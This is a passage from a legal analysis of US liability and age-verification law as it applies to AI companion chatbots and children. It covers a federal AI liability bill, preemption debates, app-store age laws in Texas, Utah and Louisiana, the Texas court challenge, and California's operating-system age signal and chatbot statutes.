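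Dismissal can also let a deployer avoid federal liability for harm it could easily have prevented. For example, a clinic that uses a tool for its intended purpose but never reads the tool's alerts has neither modified nor intentionally misused it, so the federal claim against the clinic would fail. An ordinary negligence claim under state law would probably survive, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict, but the patient might need to bring it separately.

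For the companion chatbot, both the model provider and the app developer would probably count as developers, since the bill's definition covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or owns an AI system. The app store is probably neither a developer nor a deployer. The bill would also void terms that unreasonably limit liability, so a $100 cap on damages in a consumer contract would probably be void.

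Developers have reasonable objections to the bill. Unlike the European directive, it has no exception for volunteers who publish free software, so a hobbyist could face strict liability for a model that somebody else put to commercial use. National Law Review notes that the bill would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment if the victim sued afterwards. Companies can't go back and take more care, so that provision would compensate victims without improving safety. A few amendments could fix both problems without changing the rest of the bill. It too was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*.

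### Federal preemption as of December 2026

Congress could preempt many of these state laws and has tried to more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name.

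EPIC, the privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It is right about a president acting alone, because an executive order can't repeal a state law. Its claim about agencies is slightly too strong, because a federal agency can override state law if Congress has given it that power.

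In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the preemption covers state laws related to AI development. That wording suggests the bill threatens SB 53, which regulates model providers, more than the notices Colorado will require from employers and banks.

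The November midterm elections didn't resolve the matter. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, although the new Congress could produce a federal standard. As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally preempts state AI laws, so they remain valid unless a court blocks them or a narrower federal law conflicts with them.

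Supporters of preemption have a fair complaint about cost. A small company that sells hiring software in 50 states may need a lawyer to determine whether it counts as a developer under each state's law, and a large competitor can afford that more easily. A single federal rule would help if it imposed real duties.

For injured people, the most important detail of a federal AI law would be whether it preempted state lawsuits as well as state regulations. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court read a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices to include ordinary negligence claims. A patient injured when his heart catheter burst couldn't pursue his main claims against the manufacturer, because federal regulators had reviewed the device's safety and approved it before it went on sale. If Congress used the word "requirements" in an AI law without requiring a comparable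 review, model providers could gain the same immunity without the safety check that justified it.

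## App-store age laws in Utah, Texas and Louisiana, 2025 to 2026

Some of the state laws that Congress might preempt assign safety duties to app stores. Utah passed the first App Store Accountability Act in March 2025, and Texas, Louisiana and Alabama followed, according to Alston & Bird's *Louisiana Delays App Store Accountability Effective Date to July 2027*. Under these laws, the store verifies each user's age and gets a parent's consent before a child downloads an app, and the app's developer then uses the results. The laws in Utah, Texas and Louisiana don't mention AI, but they cover companion chatbots like any other app. Of these three, only the Texas law's duties have begun.

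### What the store and the developer have to do

Texas's App Store Accountability Act illustrates the basic design of these laws. When someone in Texas opens an account, the store must use a "commercially reasonable" method to place them in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. If the user is a minor, the store must verify that a parent or guardian is an adult with authority over the child, then link the two accounts. The parent or guardian must approve each download and purchase separately, because Texas forbids blanket consent.

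When the store asks a parent for consent, it shows the app's age rating, the reasons for the rating and what the app does with personal data. The developer must provide the ratings for the app and everything sold inside it. If the developer makes a significant change, such as adding advertisements, it must notify the store, which must ask the parent for consent again.

The store also gives the developer access to each user's age group and the parent's answer. The developer must build a system that uses this information to verify ages and consent, but it has few other duties. Texas allows developers to use the age data to apply restrictions and safety settings, but doesn't require them to have any. If the twelve-year-old's mother approves the companion chatbot, its maker will learn that the girl is under 13, but the chatbot can keep flirting with her without its maker breaking this particular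 law.

A law can sensibly excuse app developers from repeating the store's age check without excusing them from designing their products with children in mind. The Utah, Texas and Louisiana laws differ in how well they separate the two exemptions.

### Who wanted the laws

Meta, X and Snap praised Utah's law, and Google opposed it. The dispute then moved to Louisiana, with Apple and Google on one side and Meta and X on the other, according to Privacy Daily's *Tech Industry Divided Over Advancing Louisiana App Store Bill* (2025). The state's House passed the bill unanimously before the Senate committee held its hearing. Apple and Google registered their opposition but sent nobody to testify at the hearing.

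Apple doesn't want legal responsibility for verifying ages, obtaining consent or ensuring that developers follow the rules, according to *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (Sellers, 2026). Apple's Tim Cook has suggested that parents instead supply a child's age when they create the child's account, which is closer to California's approach.

Industry-funded groups did much of the public campaigning. The Digital Childhood Alliance, which offers legislators a model bill, has reportedly received money from Meta. ACT | The App Association, which campaigned against the Louisiana bill in the name of small businesses, gets much of its funding from Apple. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members have included Apple, Google and Meta, sued to stop the Texas law, even though Meta supports laws of this kind.

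ACT | The App Association's *Here's What YOU Need to Know About HB 570* (2025) warned that Louisiana's bill would force apps to collect and store age data and would increase local companies' legal liability. The first warning was overstated, at least for the version that passed, which didn't require developers to keep more data than they needed to verify age and consent. The second was more accurate, because a developer that learns a user's age may take on duties under other laws.

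### Texas excuses both companies

Under section 121.026(b) of the Texas law, a store isn't liable for failing to verify an age or obtain consent if it used "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith. Apple and Google run the stores on nearly all American phones, so the standard may be whatever those two companies do. It would be hard to show that Apple's check fell below industry standards if Google's was no better. The safe harbour doesn't protect a store that knowingly misleads a parent about an app or improperly shares age data.

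Section 121.056(c) excuses a developer that fails to verify a user's age or a parent's consent if it relied in good faith on the store's information. Section 121.056(b) excuses an incorrect age rating if the developer applied widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith.

Suppose the twelve-year-old opens an account using her older cousin's driving licence. The store follows the standard procedure and records her as an adult, and the chatbot's maker relies on the store's signal. Neither company is liable under this law. That seems fair if both behaved properly, since punishing every mistake would lead stores to check everyone more intrusively.

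Shielding the developer would be much less fair if the girl then told the chatbot her real age, as the girl in the PolyBuzz lawsuit allegedly did. A developer that knows about the message and keeps treating her as an adult can hardly claim good faith. But the Texas law doesn't define good faith or tell developers what to do with conflicting evidence. The developer might reply that people on a role-playing app often pretend to be someone else, or that nobody at the company read the message.

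Section 121.055(c) of the Texas law provides that nothing in the chapter "relieves a social media platform from doing age verification as required by law". If another valid statute requires Instagram to check its users' ages, the app store's age signal doesn't release Meta from that duty. The provision covers only social media platforms, so a chatbot company might argue that Texas meant to treat it more leniently.

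The broader savings clause, section 121.102, makes the chapter's remedies additional to "any other action or remedy provided by law". The girl's parents could therefore still sue the store or the developer for negligence, though the safe harbours might help the defendants. American courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and a company within the safe harbour could argue that it had committed no breach for which the law holds it responsible. It could also argue that using the store's signal was reasonable care. A jury might accept this argument about the age check, but it doesn't apply to a complaint about how the chatbot's character treats a child whose age the developer knows.

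### Utah's age check may have no enforcer

The main duties in Utah's law were due to start on 6 May 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (HB 498, 2026) postponed them by a year and changed several of them. Stores will have a further 12 months to check the ages of existing account holders. The law doesn't require anyone to block an app installed before the duties begin, unless a parent withdraws consent or the app changes significantly. A child who installs a companion chatbot in April 2027 may therefore be able to keep it without anyone asking her parents.

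Utah's law gives a safe harbour only to developers. To qualify, a developer must have relied in good faith on the store's age data and, for a minor, on the store's notice of parental consent, and must also have complied with the section that contains the developer's duties. The second condition makes the safe harbour nearly circular, since a developer that has met all its duties usually has no violation to excuse. The protection could still matter if a store wrongly marked a child as an adult and the developer then enforced its terms of service against the child.

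The safe harbour "applies only to actions brought under this chapter" and doesn't limit liability under other laws. This wording protects the parents' negligence claim better than the Texas law does, because a developer can't easily argue that the safe harbour covers claims under other laws.

Utah also has a better rule for conflicting ages. When a developer first sets up its own safety features or defaults, it must use the lowest age category indicated by either the store's data or data it collected itself. If the store marks the girl as an adult but she has given the app her true birth date, the app must start her on its settings for children. Parents can change those settings later. This rule stops the developer from using the store's mistake as an excuse, but it has no effect if the developer, such as the maker of a companion app, has created no special settings for children.

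HB 498 also weakened developers' duty to use the store's data. The 2025 law required them to use it to enforce their own age restrictions, comply with other laws and implement their own safety features. The amended law limits their use of the data to those purposes but no longer contains a general duty to use it.

On the other hand, a developer can now ask a store to prevent minors from downloading its app, and the store must comply. This precaution would take very little effort for the developer of a companion app intended for adults, and one that didn't take it might have trouble explaining why to a jury.

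Enforcement is the larger problem, because the right to sue under the amended law doesn't cover the duties to verify age and get consent before a download, which are in a different subsection. Only a harmed minor or the minor's parent can sue, and only over listed prohibitions. These bar a store from enforcing a contract against a minor without parental consent, knowingly misrepresenting the information it gives parents, or improperly sharing age data. Developers face similar prohibitions.

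Suppose a store illegally gives the girl's age data to two advertisers and this harms her. If each disclosure is a violation, her parents could recover at least $2,000 plus legal costs. But this law doesn't let them sue the store for failing to check her age before letting her download the chatbot.

This gap predates HB 498, because the private right to sue in the 2025 version also covered only the prohibitions. But HB 498 removed two provisions of the earlier version, one that treated some misrepresentations as deceptive trade practices and one that let the state's consumer protection division make rules about age verification.

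The state might still be able to act under another law, for example if a store falsely advertised that it had verified users' ages. A store that skips the check also may be unable to enforce its terms against children. But neither gives a family a direct remedy for the missing check. If a developer relies on a store's careless age check, the law may protect the developer from liability without giving anyone a clear way to make the store check more carefully.

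### Louisiana rejected the developer's excuse, then changed course

An early version of Louisiana's 2025 bill excused developers that relied in good faith on a store's age and consent data. The Louisiana Legislature's *Conference Committee Report* (2025) confirms that negotiators from the two chambers agreed to remove that excuse. They also added a sentence making stores and developers "separately responsible" for any data they chose to rely on.

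The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 570* (2025) kept both changes and also had a lowest-age rule like Utah's. It still gave a defence to developers that had met all their duties, but relying on the store in good faith wasn't enough. Claims that Louisiana rejected the developer's safe harbour are therefore correct about the 2025 law, which never took effect.

In May 2026, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 977* (2026) repealed the state's earlier app-store age law before it was due to take effect and replaced it with one that begins on 1 July 2027. The new law drops the sentence on separate responsibility. If a developer's own information conflicts with the store's age signal, the developer may now rely on the store's signal unless the developer has "actual knowledge that its internal signal is more accurate". The law's example is a user who has supplied proof of age. A developer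 with such knowledge must use its own information or the lower of the two ages.

Suppose a companion app estimates from a girl's messages that she is 12, while the app store lists her as 16. In Utah, the estimate would probably count as the developer's own age data, so the app would have to default to its settings for children. In Louisiana, the developer could use the store's age unless it knew that its own estimate was more accurate. It would be more likely to know this if it had tested its estimates against users' real ages. Louisiana's rule, like Colorado's law on automated decisions, therefore gives companies a reason to limit what they find out.

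The 2026 law also says that if another law requires a developer to verify ages, the developer may rely on the store's signal instead of doing its own check. Social media companies wanted this benefit from a store check. Louisiana makes an exception for developers covered by its age-verification law for pornographic material, which must still do their own checks.

Louisiana's law also protects a store from liability if the store demonstrates "a good faith effort to comply". Unlike in Texas, the store doesn't have to show that it followed industry standards. To check a child's age, Louisiana accepts a method that includes ordinary account information and a statement by someone the store reasonably believes to be the parent. A store could therefore make a modest effort, get the age wrong and still avoid a fine.

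Louisiana's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $10,000 per violation, but must first give a company 45 days to fix the problem. The law makes it easier for developers to satisfy their age-checking duties. As in Utah, its protections apply only to claims under the law itself and leave other remedies in place, including ordinary negligence claims.

| | Texas | Utah, as amended | Louisiana, 2026 law |
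|---|---|---|---|
| When duties begin | In effect while an appeal continues | 6 May 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Store's defence | Industry standards, applied consistently and in good faith | No separate safe harbour | Good-faith effort to comply |
| Developer's defence for age checks | Good-faith reliance on the store | Good-faith reliance and compliance with its duties | Compliance with its duties, which allow reliance on the store |
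| If the store and developer have different ages for a user | No specific rule | Lowest age for initial safety defaults | Store's age, unless the developer knows its own is more accurate |
| Enforcement under the law | Texas's deceptive trade practices law | Harmed minors and parents, over listed prohibitions only | Attorney general |

### What a store's signal does to Meta's knowledge

Some critics suspect that social media companies want these laws not only to save money on age checks but also to avoid duties under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. COPPA applies to online services directed at children under 13, and to a general service such as Instagram if the company has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. A covered company must notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent, with limited exceptions. These critics think that if app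 stores become responsible for age, Meta could cite a store's signal that a user is an adult and deny having actual knowledge that the user is under 13.

The usual reply is that an age signal from the store gives the developer knowledge of the user's age. All three states define their youngest age group as under 13, the same cutoff COPPA uses. If a store sends Instagram a signal that a user is in that group, Meta can't plausibly claim not to know that the user is a child. Meta also can't ignore the signal in Texas, because developers there have to build a system that uses it.

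The reply is correct when the store's age signal is accurate. If the store wrongly marks a child as an adult and Meta has no other evidence, Meta probably lacks actual knowledge that the user is a child. But it would probably have lacked that knowledge without the app-store law too.

The dispute is about a child whom the app store marks as an adult while Meta has evidence that the child is a minor. In a 2023 lawsuit, state attorneys general alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13 users on Instagram since early 2019. If Apple marked one of those users as an adult, Meta would still have the report, but it could argue that it had conflicting information and reasonably believed the store. That argument might work against a vague report from a stranger, but it should fail if the child's mother had sent Meta a birth certificate.

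A state safe harbour can't change this federal test, because a state can't excuse a company from a duty that Congress imposed. Utah and Louisiana also expressly limit their safe harbours to claims under their own laws. The claim that an app-store law would erase Meta's knowledge is therefore mostly wrong as a matter of law, though Meta could still use an incorrect signal as evidence.

A parent's permission to install an app doesn't automatically satisfy the federal COPPA rule, which requires consent to the service's collection and use of the child's personal information. A parent who lets a child download Instagram has approved a download, after seeing a description of the app's data practices. A well-designed store process might collect both kinds of consent at once.

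Correct age signals will probably cause more trouble for small developers than for Meta. Meta's rules already exclude children under 13, so it can close an account when a signal shows that the user is under 13. The maker of a simple drawing app may have collected data from users of all ages without asking how old they were. Once it learns that some of them are under 13, it must comply with COPPA or stop collecting their data. This is the strongest version of ACT's complaint about legal liability. But the law should work this way if the aim is to protect children, though small developers may need help to comply.

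### The Texas law in court

CCIA and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, an advocacy group, sued separately in October 2025, arguing that the Texas law violates the First Amendment. On 23 December, nine days before the law was due to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it. CCIA's *Judge Blocks Texas’s App Store Accountability Act as Unconstitutional Speech Restriction* (2025) reports that the order barred enforcement against anyone, not just the groups that had sued.

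Pitman compared the Texas law to one that would require every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a teenager could enter (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). He applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which generally requires a state to use the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling aim.

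Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On 28 May 2026, three judges let the law take effect for the time being in a two-paragraph order that gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026). Goldman, a law professor, objects in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that an unexplained order is almost impossible to appeal. Goldman opposes all mandatory online age checks, but this objection would be equally valid if the order had kept the law blocked.

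The Fifth Circuit gave its reasons a week later, on 4 June, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), which suspended Pitman's injunction until the court could decide the appeal. The court reasoned that app listings propose commercial transactions, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. Texas would then need to show only a reasonable fit between the law and an important aim such as protecting children. The court also suggested that the law might not regulate speech.

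The court also thought Pitman's injunction was too broad, and that any relief should probably protect only the plaintiffs and identified members of CCIA. That limit would matter less if those members included Apple and Google, which run the app stores most Texans use.

The Fifth Circuit order's remarks on good faith concern the rules on age ratings, which Pitman had found too vague. The court reasoned that the developer supplies the rating, so an app store that passes it on can't "knowingly misrepresent" it. It read the law as contemplating that the store would rely in good faith on the developer's information. It added that the developer also isn't liable for a wrong rating if it applied widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith.

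Suppose a companion chatbot's developer honestly answers a standard questionnaire that doesn't ask about emotional dependence or sexual role play, and the app is rated 13 and over. A mother relies on the rating shown in the store when she approves the download for her fourteen-year-old. On the court's reading, neither the developer nor the store would be liable under the Texas law for the misleading rating. The mother made the final decision, although she knew less about the chatbot than either company.

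The court's reasoning goes too far if it means that a store can never knowingly misrepresent a developer's rating. If a store learns from its own reviewers, or from hundreds of complaints, that a rating is false but keeps showing it to parents, it is no longer relying on the developer in good faith. The order doesn't discuss that situation or decide whether an app developer can rely on a store's incorrect age signal, which a different safe harbour covers.

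The order has other limits. It decided only whether the law could operate during the appeal, and Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the sentence granting the request. Two judges therefore supported the reasoning, which was a prediction of how the appeal would turn out. They also weren't asked to decide what an injured child could recover.

The challengers asked the U.S. Supreme Court to intervene, but it refused on 6 July (docket for *No. 25A1389*, 2026). Cobler and Nguyen report that the Court gave no explanation. The refusal left the law in effect but didn't decide whether it was constitutional.

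The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on 4 August. According to CCIA (2026), the question was whether Pitman had been right to block the law or Texas could keep enforcing it while the full case continued, which might take years. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. In October, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), the full court vacated a three-judge panel's July decision on another Texas law, about filtering online content for minors, and agreed to rehear the case. The rehearing could change the constitutional rules that the app-store panel has to apply.

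At the August hearing, the state's lawyer argued that the app-store law regulates contracts between children and technology companies. The Digital Childhood Alliance had made much the same argument for its model bill, according to Route Fifty's *Louisiana becomes third state to pass app store accountability law* (2025). The argument is plausible because a child who downloads an app usually has to accept its terms. All three laws also prevent a store or developer from enforcing those terms against a minor without the required parental consent.

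Parental consent might give companies a new defence. If a parent has approved the download, a chatbot company may argue that its terms bind the child, including any liability cap or arbitration clause (a promise to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court). None of the three laws gives consent this effect, and American courts disagree about how far a parent can give up a child's right to sue. The Fifth Circuit cited testimony that children agree to arbitration terms they can't understand, and many parents who tap "approve" won't have read those terms either. Legislators could remove the problem by specifying that parental consent to a download doesn't waive or limit any claim for injury.

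### The bills in Congress

The federal App Store Accountability Act, which Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced in 2025, would replace the state laws, and the private lawsuits they allow, with a similar national law. A national rule would spare small developers from following different procedures for conflicting ages in Utah and Louisiana. But it could remove Utah's lowest-age rule and Texas's clause on social media platforms unless Congress included equivalents.

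The Parents Over Platforms Act would divide the work differently. Stores would pass on age information, and app developers would take more responsibility for what children experience in their apps. This division makes more economic sense because only the developer can change the chatbot.

The House passed the KIDS Act, a broader package on children's online safety, by 267 to 117 in June 2026. Democrats and parents' groups had objected that earlier House proposals on the subject would displace stronger state protections. The House vote alone doesn't preempt any state law. Any of these three bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will expire.

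If Congress passes a national age-check law, the savings clauses in the state laws won't protect an injured family's claims from preemption, because a state can't preserve a claim that Congress has validly displaced. The federal law would need its own savings clause, which should explicitly name negligence and product liability claims. Otherwise, an app store or chatbot company could argue, as the catheter maker did in *Riegel*, that a federal rule about age checks also bars lawsuits over later harm.

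## California's operating-system age signal, 2025 to 2026

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a phone's operating system to ask for the user's age once, during setup. Unlike the app-store laws in Texas, Utah and Louisiana, it does not require anyone to check the answer. California then treats the developer of every app that receives the answer as knowing the user's age.

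Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act, AB 1043, in October 2025 and an amending bill, AB 1856, on 10 September 2026. The original act excused companies that send a wrong age, and the amended act also excuses companies that receive one.

### From a typed birth date to legal knowledge

The bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces both texts, in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025) and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). As amended, the act works like this:

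1. When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system must ask for the birth date or age of the device's primary user. The act expects an adult to answer, but nobody has to verify the answer or who gave it.
2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. The app store must request this signal from the operating system and pass it to any developer that asks.
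4. The developer must request the signal when a user downloads the app and launches it.
5. Once the developer has the signal, the act deems it to have actual knowledge of the user's age range, "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal".

The last step matters because many duties towards children depend on what a company knows. California's privacy law, for example, restricts the sale of children's data only if a business has actual knowledge of their age, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company that never asked users their age could avoid that restriction. The law firm Goodwin (2025) expects the new knowledge to have a "cascading effect" on developers' duties under COPPA and state privacy laws.

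Deemed knowledge can also protect a developer. If a phone reports that a twelve-year-old is 18 or over, the developer can argue that the law deems it to know she is an adult. This puts the developer in a better position than simply not knowing her age, when it might still have to explain why it never found out.

A developer with "internal clear and convincing information" that the user's age is different must use that information instead of the signal, and the act then deems the developer to know the age the information indicates. American courts use "clear and convincing" for a standard of proof well above "more likely than not", but the act doesn't explain how to apply the phrase to an app's records. AB 1856 adds examples of such information, such as an age that an account holder has given for someone else's profile. The examples arose from complaints by streaming services, which already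 let parents set up children's profiles on shared accounts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026).

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. The developer of a companion app with 200 child users in California that never requested the signal could owe the state up to $500,000, or $1.5 million if the violation was intentional.

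The act doesn't require anyone to block a download, obtain a parent's consent or make an app safer. An earlier version required parental consent for users under 16, but the bill's author agreed to remove that requirement after objections about free speech and about children with unsupportive parents. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* concludes that the 2025 act shifts liability to the app developer, which has to work out what other laws require once it knows a user's age.

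California also declined to let developers have app stores block minors from their apps, an option Utah now gives them. The Motion Picture Association asked for this option, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that any developer could use it to escape laws on children, and that children would lose access to valuable apps. The objection is sensible for a news or homework app but weak for a companion app designed for adults. The legislature could have limited the option to such apps.

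### The shield becomes two-way

| | 2025 act | After AB 1856 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and app store | Not liable for a wrong signal, or for the conduct of a developer that receives a signal | The same |
| App developer | No equivalent protection | Not liable for a wrong signal, or for the conduct of an operating system that sent it |
| Model provider | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Each company must make a "good faith effort to comply" with the act, taking account of available technology and reasonable technical limitations.

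California legislators had already considered protecting developers in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Age verification signals* (2025) analysed a version of AB 1043 in July 2025 that presumed a developer complied with any state law requiring age verification or parental consent if it relied on the signal in good faith. "Credible evidence" of a different age would have defeated the presumption. Newsom signed the act three months later without this provision. The 2026 shield is an immunity instead of a presumption, and its wording doesn't mention other laws.

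The shield protects operating systems and stores much more broadly than developers, though its two halves look symmetrical. An operating system's relevant conduct is mostly sending a signal, while a developer's could include everything its chatbot writes to a child. If a court read the words "any conduct by a developer" literally, a store that passed on the signal properly might claim immunity for the chatbot's whole relationship with the child.

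Under this act, none of the three companies is answerable for a wrong age signal if all of them acted in good faith. The person who typed the wrong date probably isn't either, because the act requires the operating system to demand an answer but doesn't expressly require the answer to be true.

The attorney general could still act against an operating system provider that never asked for a user's age, a store that failed to pass on the signal, or a developer that ignored it. A developer would also violate the act if it wilfully disregarded its own clear evidence that the signal was wrong, but this rule applies only to developers. If Apple or Google had strong reason to think that a user with an adult signal was a child, the act wouldn't expressly require the company to correct the signal, although it might lose the good-faith defence if it didn't.

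There is a good argument for excusing honest mistakes. If operating-system companies had to pay for every false birth date, they would probably demand identity documents from everyone, including adults. It would also be unfair to fine a developer for believing the signal when the law told it to and it had no other information. It is harder to say whether these immunities only limit the state's penalties or also block a claim by an injured child.

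### How far the immunity reaches

California's shields provide that a company "shall not be liable", without specifying under which law, whereas Utah expressly limits its safe harbour to actions under the chapter that contains it.

Section 1798.504(d) gives an injured family some help because it makes the act's protections "in addition to those provided by any other applicable law", citing California's Age-Appropriate Design Code as an example. Since that code protects children, "protections" most naturally means protections for children, not for companies. The shields also appear in the section on civil penalties, which suggests that they limit only those penalties.

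A company could make two arguments in reply. The first is that subdivision (d) preserves other protections without mentioning lawsuits or damages. The legislature evidently knew how to write a much clearer savings clause, because California's companion-chatbot law, signed on the same day as AB 1043, has one under which its "duties, remedies, and obligations" don't relieve a company of any others (GovBuddy's *SB 243* (2025)).

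The second argument comes from the act's rule on shared devices, which begins "This title does not impose liability" and so limits only liability under the act. The company could argue that the legislature left those words out of the shields because it wanted the shields to cover liability under other laws too.

The narrower reading is better. Courts usually expect clear language before they read a statute as abolishing ordinary negligence claims, and it would be strange for a law about age signals to do so in passing. But a family might have to litigate the point before a court considered what the chatbot did. Adding a sentence like Utah's to the California law would avoid that.

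### A reward for not looking

The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) represents companies that sell age checks, so its members lose business when a law accepts a typed birth date instead. They would gain from the AVPA's preferred solution, in which each higher-risk service checks ages against recognised standards, though its criticisms may still be right.

AVPA's *California's Digital Age Assurance Act* (2026) gives the example of a 15-year-old who buys a phone with cash, activates it with a prepaid SIM card and enters an adult's birth date. The phone then sends apps an adult signal. An adult can also enter a child's birth date and use the resulting signal to approach children while posing as a peer.

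In June 2026, three months before Newsom signed the final text, AVPA complained that Apple and Google were protected if the signal was wrong, while developers had to rely on it at their own risk. This left the companies producing the signal with little commercial reason to improve it. AB 1856 dealt with the unfairness to developers but probably made the accuracy problem worse, because developers with immunity have less reason to press Apple and Google for better signals.

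AVPA also warned that the act rewards companies for not looking. Suppose a companion app has 300 children among the users its signals identify as adults, and that software analysing their conversations could convincingly identify 200 of them. The developer has three options:

- Run the software and act on the results. It pays no penalty, but it loses 200 customers or has to give them a tamer product.
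- Run the software and ignore the results. It risks a penalty of up to $1.5 million for intentional violations.
- Never run the software. It keeps the customers and can say that it had only the signal.

AVPA overstates the danger of looking, because a developer that looks and then behaves well is legally safe. But not looking is still the cheapest option, and that is enough to create the bad incentive.

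The legislature tried to prevent wilful blindness by saying that a developer can't "willfully disregard" clear and convincing information that is "otherwise available" to it. The attorney general might argue that messages stored on a developer's servers are available even if nobody has analysed them. If courts accept this, leaving messages unanalysed becomes riskier. But if they decide that a developer must have noticed the information first, a company can avoid the ban by not analysing its messages.

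Ignorance of a user's age is a poor excuse when the developer has the user's conversations, which are evidence that doesn't depend on the birth date entered at setup. If a child talks about her sixth-grade teacher every evening for a month, the developer has a way to detect a wrong birth date that asking for it again would not provide.

California's lawmakers accepted an unverified age mainly to protect privacy. The California Senate Judiciary Committee stressed that the system avoids identity documents and biometric scans, and that developers receive only an age bracket. The Assembly's privacy committee added that many adolescents lack suitable documents, and that age estimates from faces or behaviour are unreliable at the ages that matter.

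The Senate analysis repeated a claim that children can't change the signal later, but the act contains no rule preventing it. The act only bars companies from prompting users to change their age. According to AVPA, a child with an Android phone can switch in minutes to a new account with a different birth date.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has the opposite worry, that penalties of up to $7,500 per child will push operating-system providers and app stores to verify ages, leading to more identity checks and biometric scanning. AVPA's prediction seems more likely under the act itself, since an operating-system provider can comply by asking users their age and isn't liable for an honest mistake. Verification may still spread, because Texas already requires it and Apple and Google might prefer to run one system nationwide.

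EFF still considers AB 1043 unconstitutional, but it dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after legislators exempted open-source operating systems and abandoned a plan to include browsers and websites (Alajaji (2026), in *A.B. 1856*). Because websites remain excluded, a companion chatbot site with no app in a store, such as Seewa AI, won't receive an age signal.

### The chatbot law and what an operator "knows"

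California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Every operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It has three further duties only towards a user it "knows is a minor":

- It must disclose that the user is interacting with AI.
- It must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.
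- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes the last duty too broadly, as preventing sexually explicit material. A chatbot might not breach this duty if it wrote a sexual scene for a twelve-year-old but included no images and didn't tell the child to do anything.

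The word "knows" gives operators another reason not to ask users their ages. During 2026, an operator that has never asked can argue that it owes none of these three duties to anyone. The age signal looked like the solution because, from January 2027, the developer of a companion app would have to request it and couldn't deny knowing what it received.

But the signal and SB 243's three duties towards known minors will never apply at the same time. On the day he signed AB 1856, Newsom also signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It was one of 13 bills on children's online safety, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The bill's text deletes the three duties and sets no special date for the deletion (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), so this should take effect on 1 January 2027, the day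 the signal begins. The stronger duties that replace them start on 1 July.

For six months, the operator of a companion app may know from the signal that a user is twelve but owe her no special duties under either chatbot law. The general rules on self-harm and disclosure will still apply, as will negligence and product liability law. The legislature probably didn't intend this gap.

From July 2027, an operator that allows children must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from, among other things, simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or suggesting that a child needs to return often. Children get at most one hour per session and two hours per day unless a parent changes the settings.

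Adam's Law drops the requirement that the operator "knows" a user is a child. The operator can determine a user's age from the operating system's signal or give every user the protections meant for children. If it can't get a signal, it must use the age check in California's law on addictive social media feeds. An operator that treats all its users as children doesn't need age assurance, although the office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, calls age assurance using the signal mandatory.

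A child who suffers actual harm can sue over breaches of the main protections, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. Children can't sue over a failure to determine their age, so only public prosecutors can enforce that duty. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

Earlier, tougher versions would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot didn't pose an unreasonable risk to minors, and would have allowed punitive damages, according to the successive summaries collected by CalMatters (2026). A general duty would have helped a family whose child was harmed in a way that isn't on the final list.

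### A twelve-year-old with an adult's phone

Suppose in August 2027 a mother in California gives her old phone to her twelve-year-old daughter and forgets to change the age in its settings. The girl installs a companion chatbot. The phone reports that she is 18 or over, and the chatbot soon starts flirting with her. She becomes seriously distressed, and her parents want to know whom they can sue.

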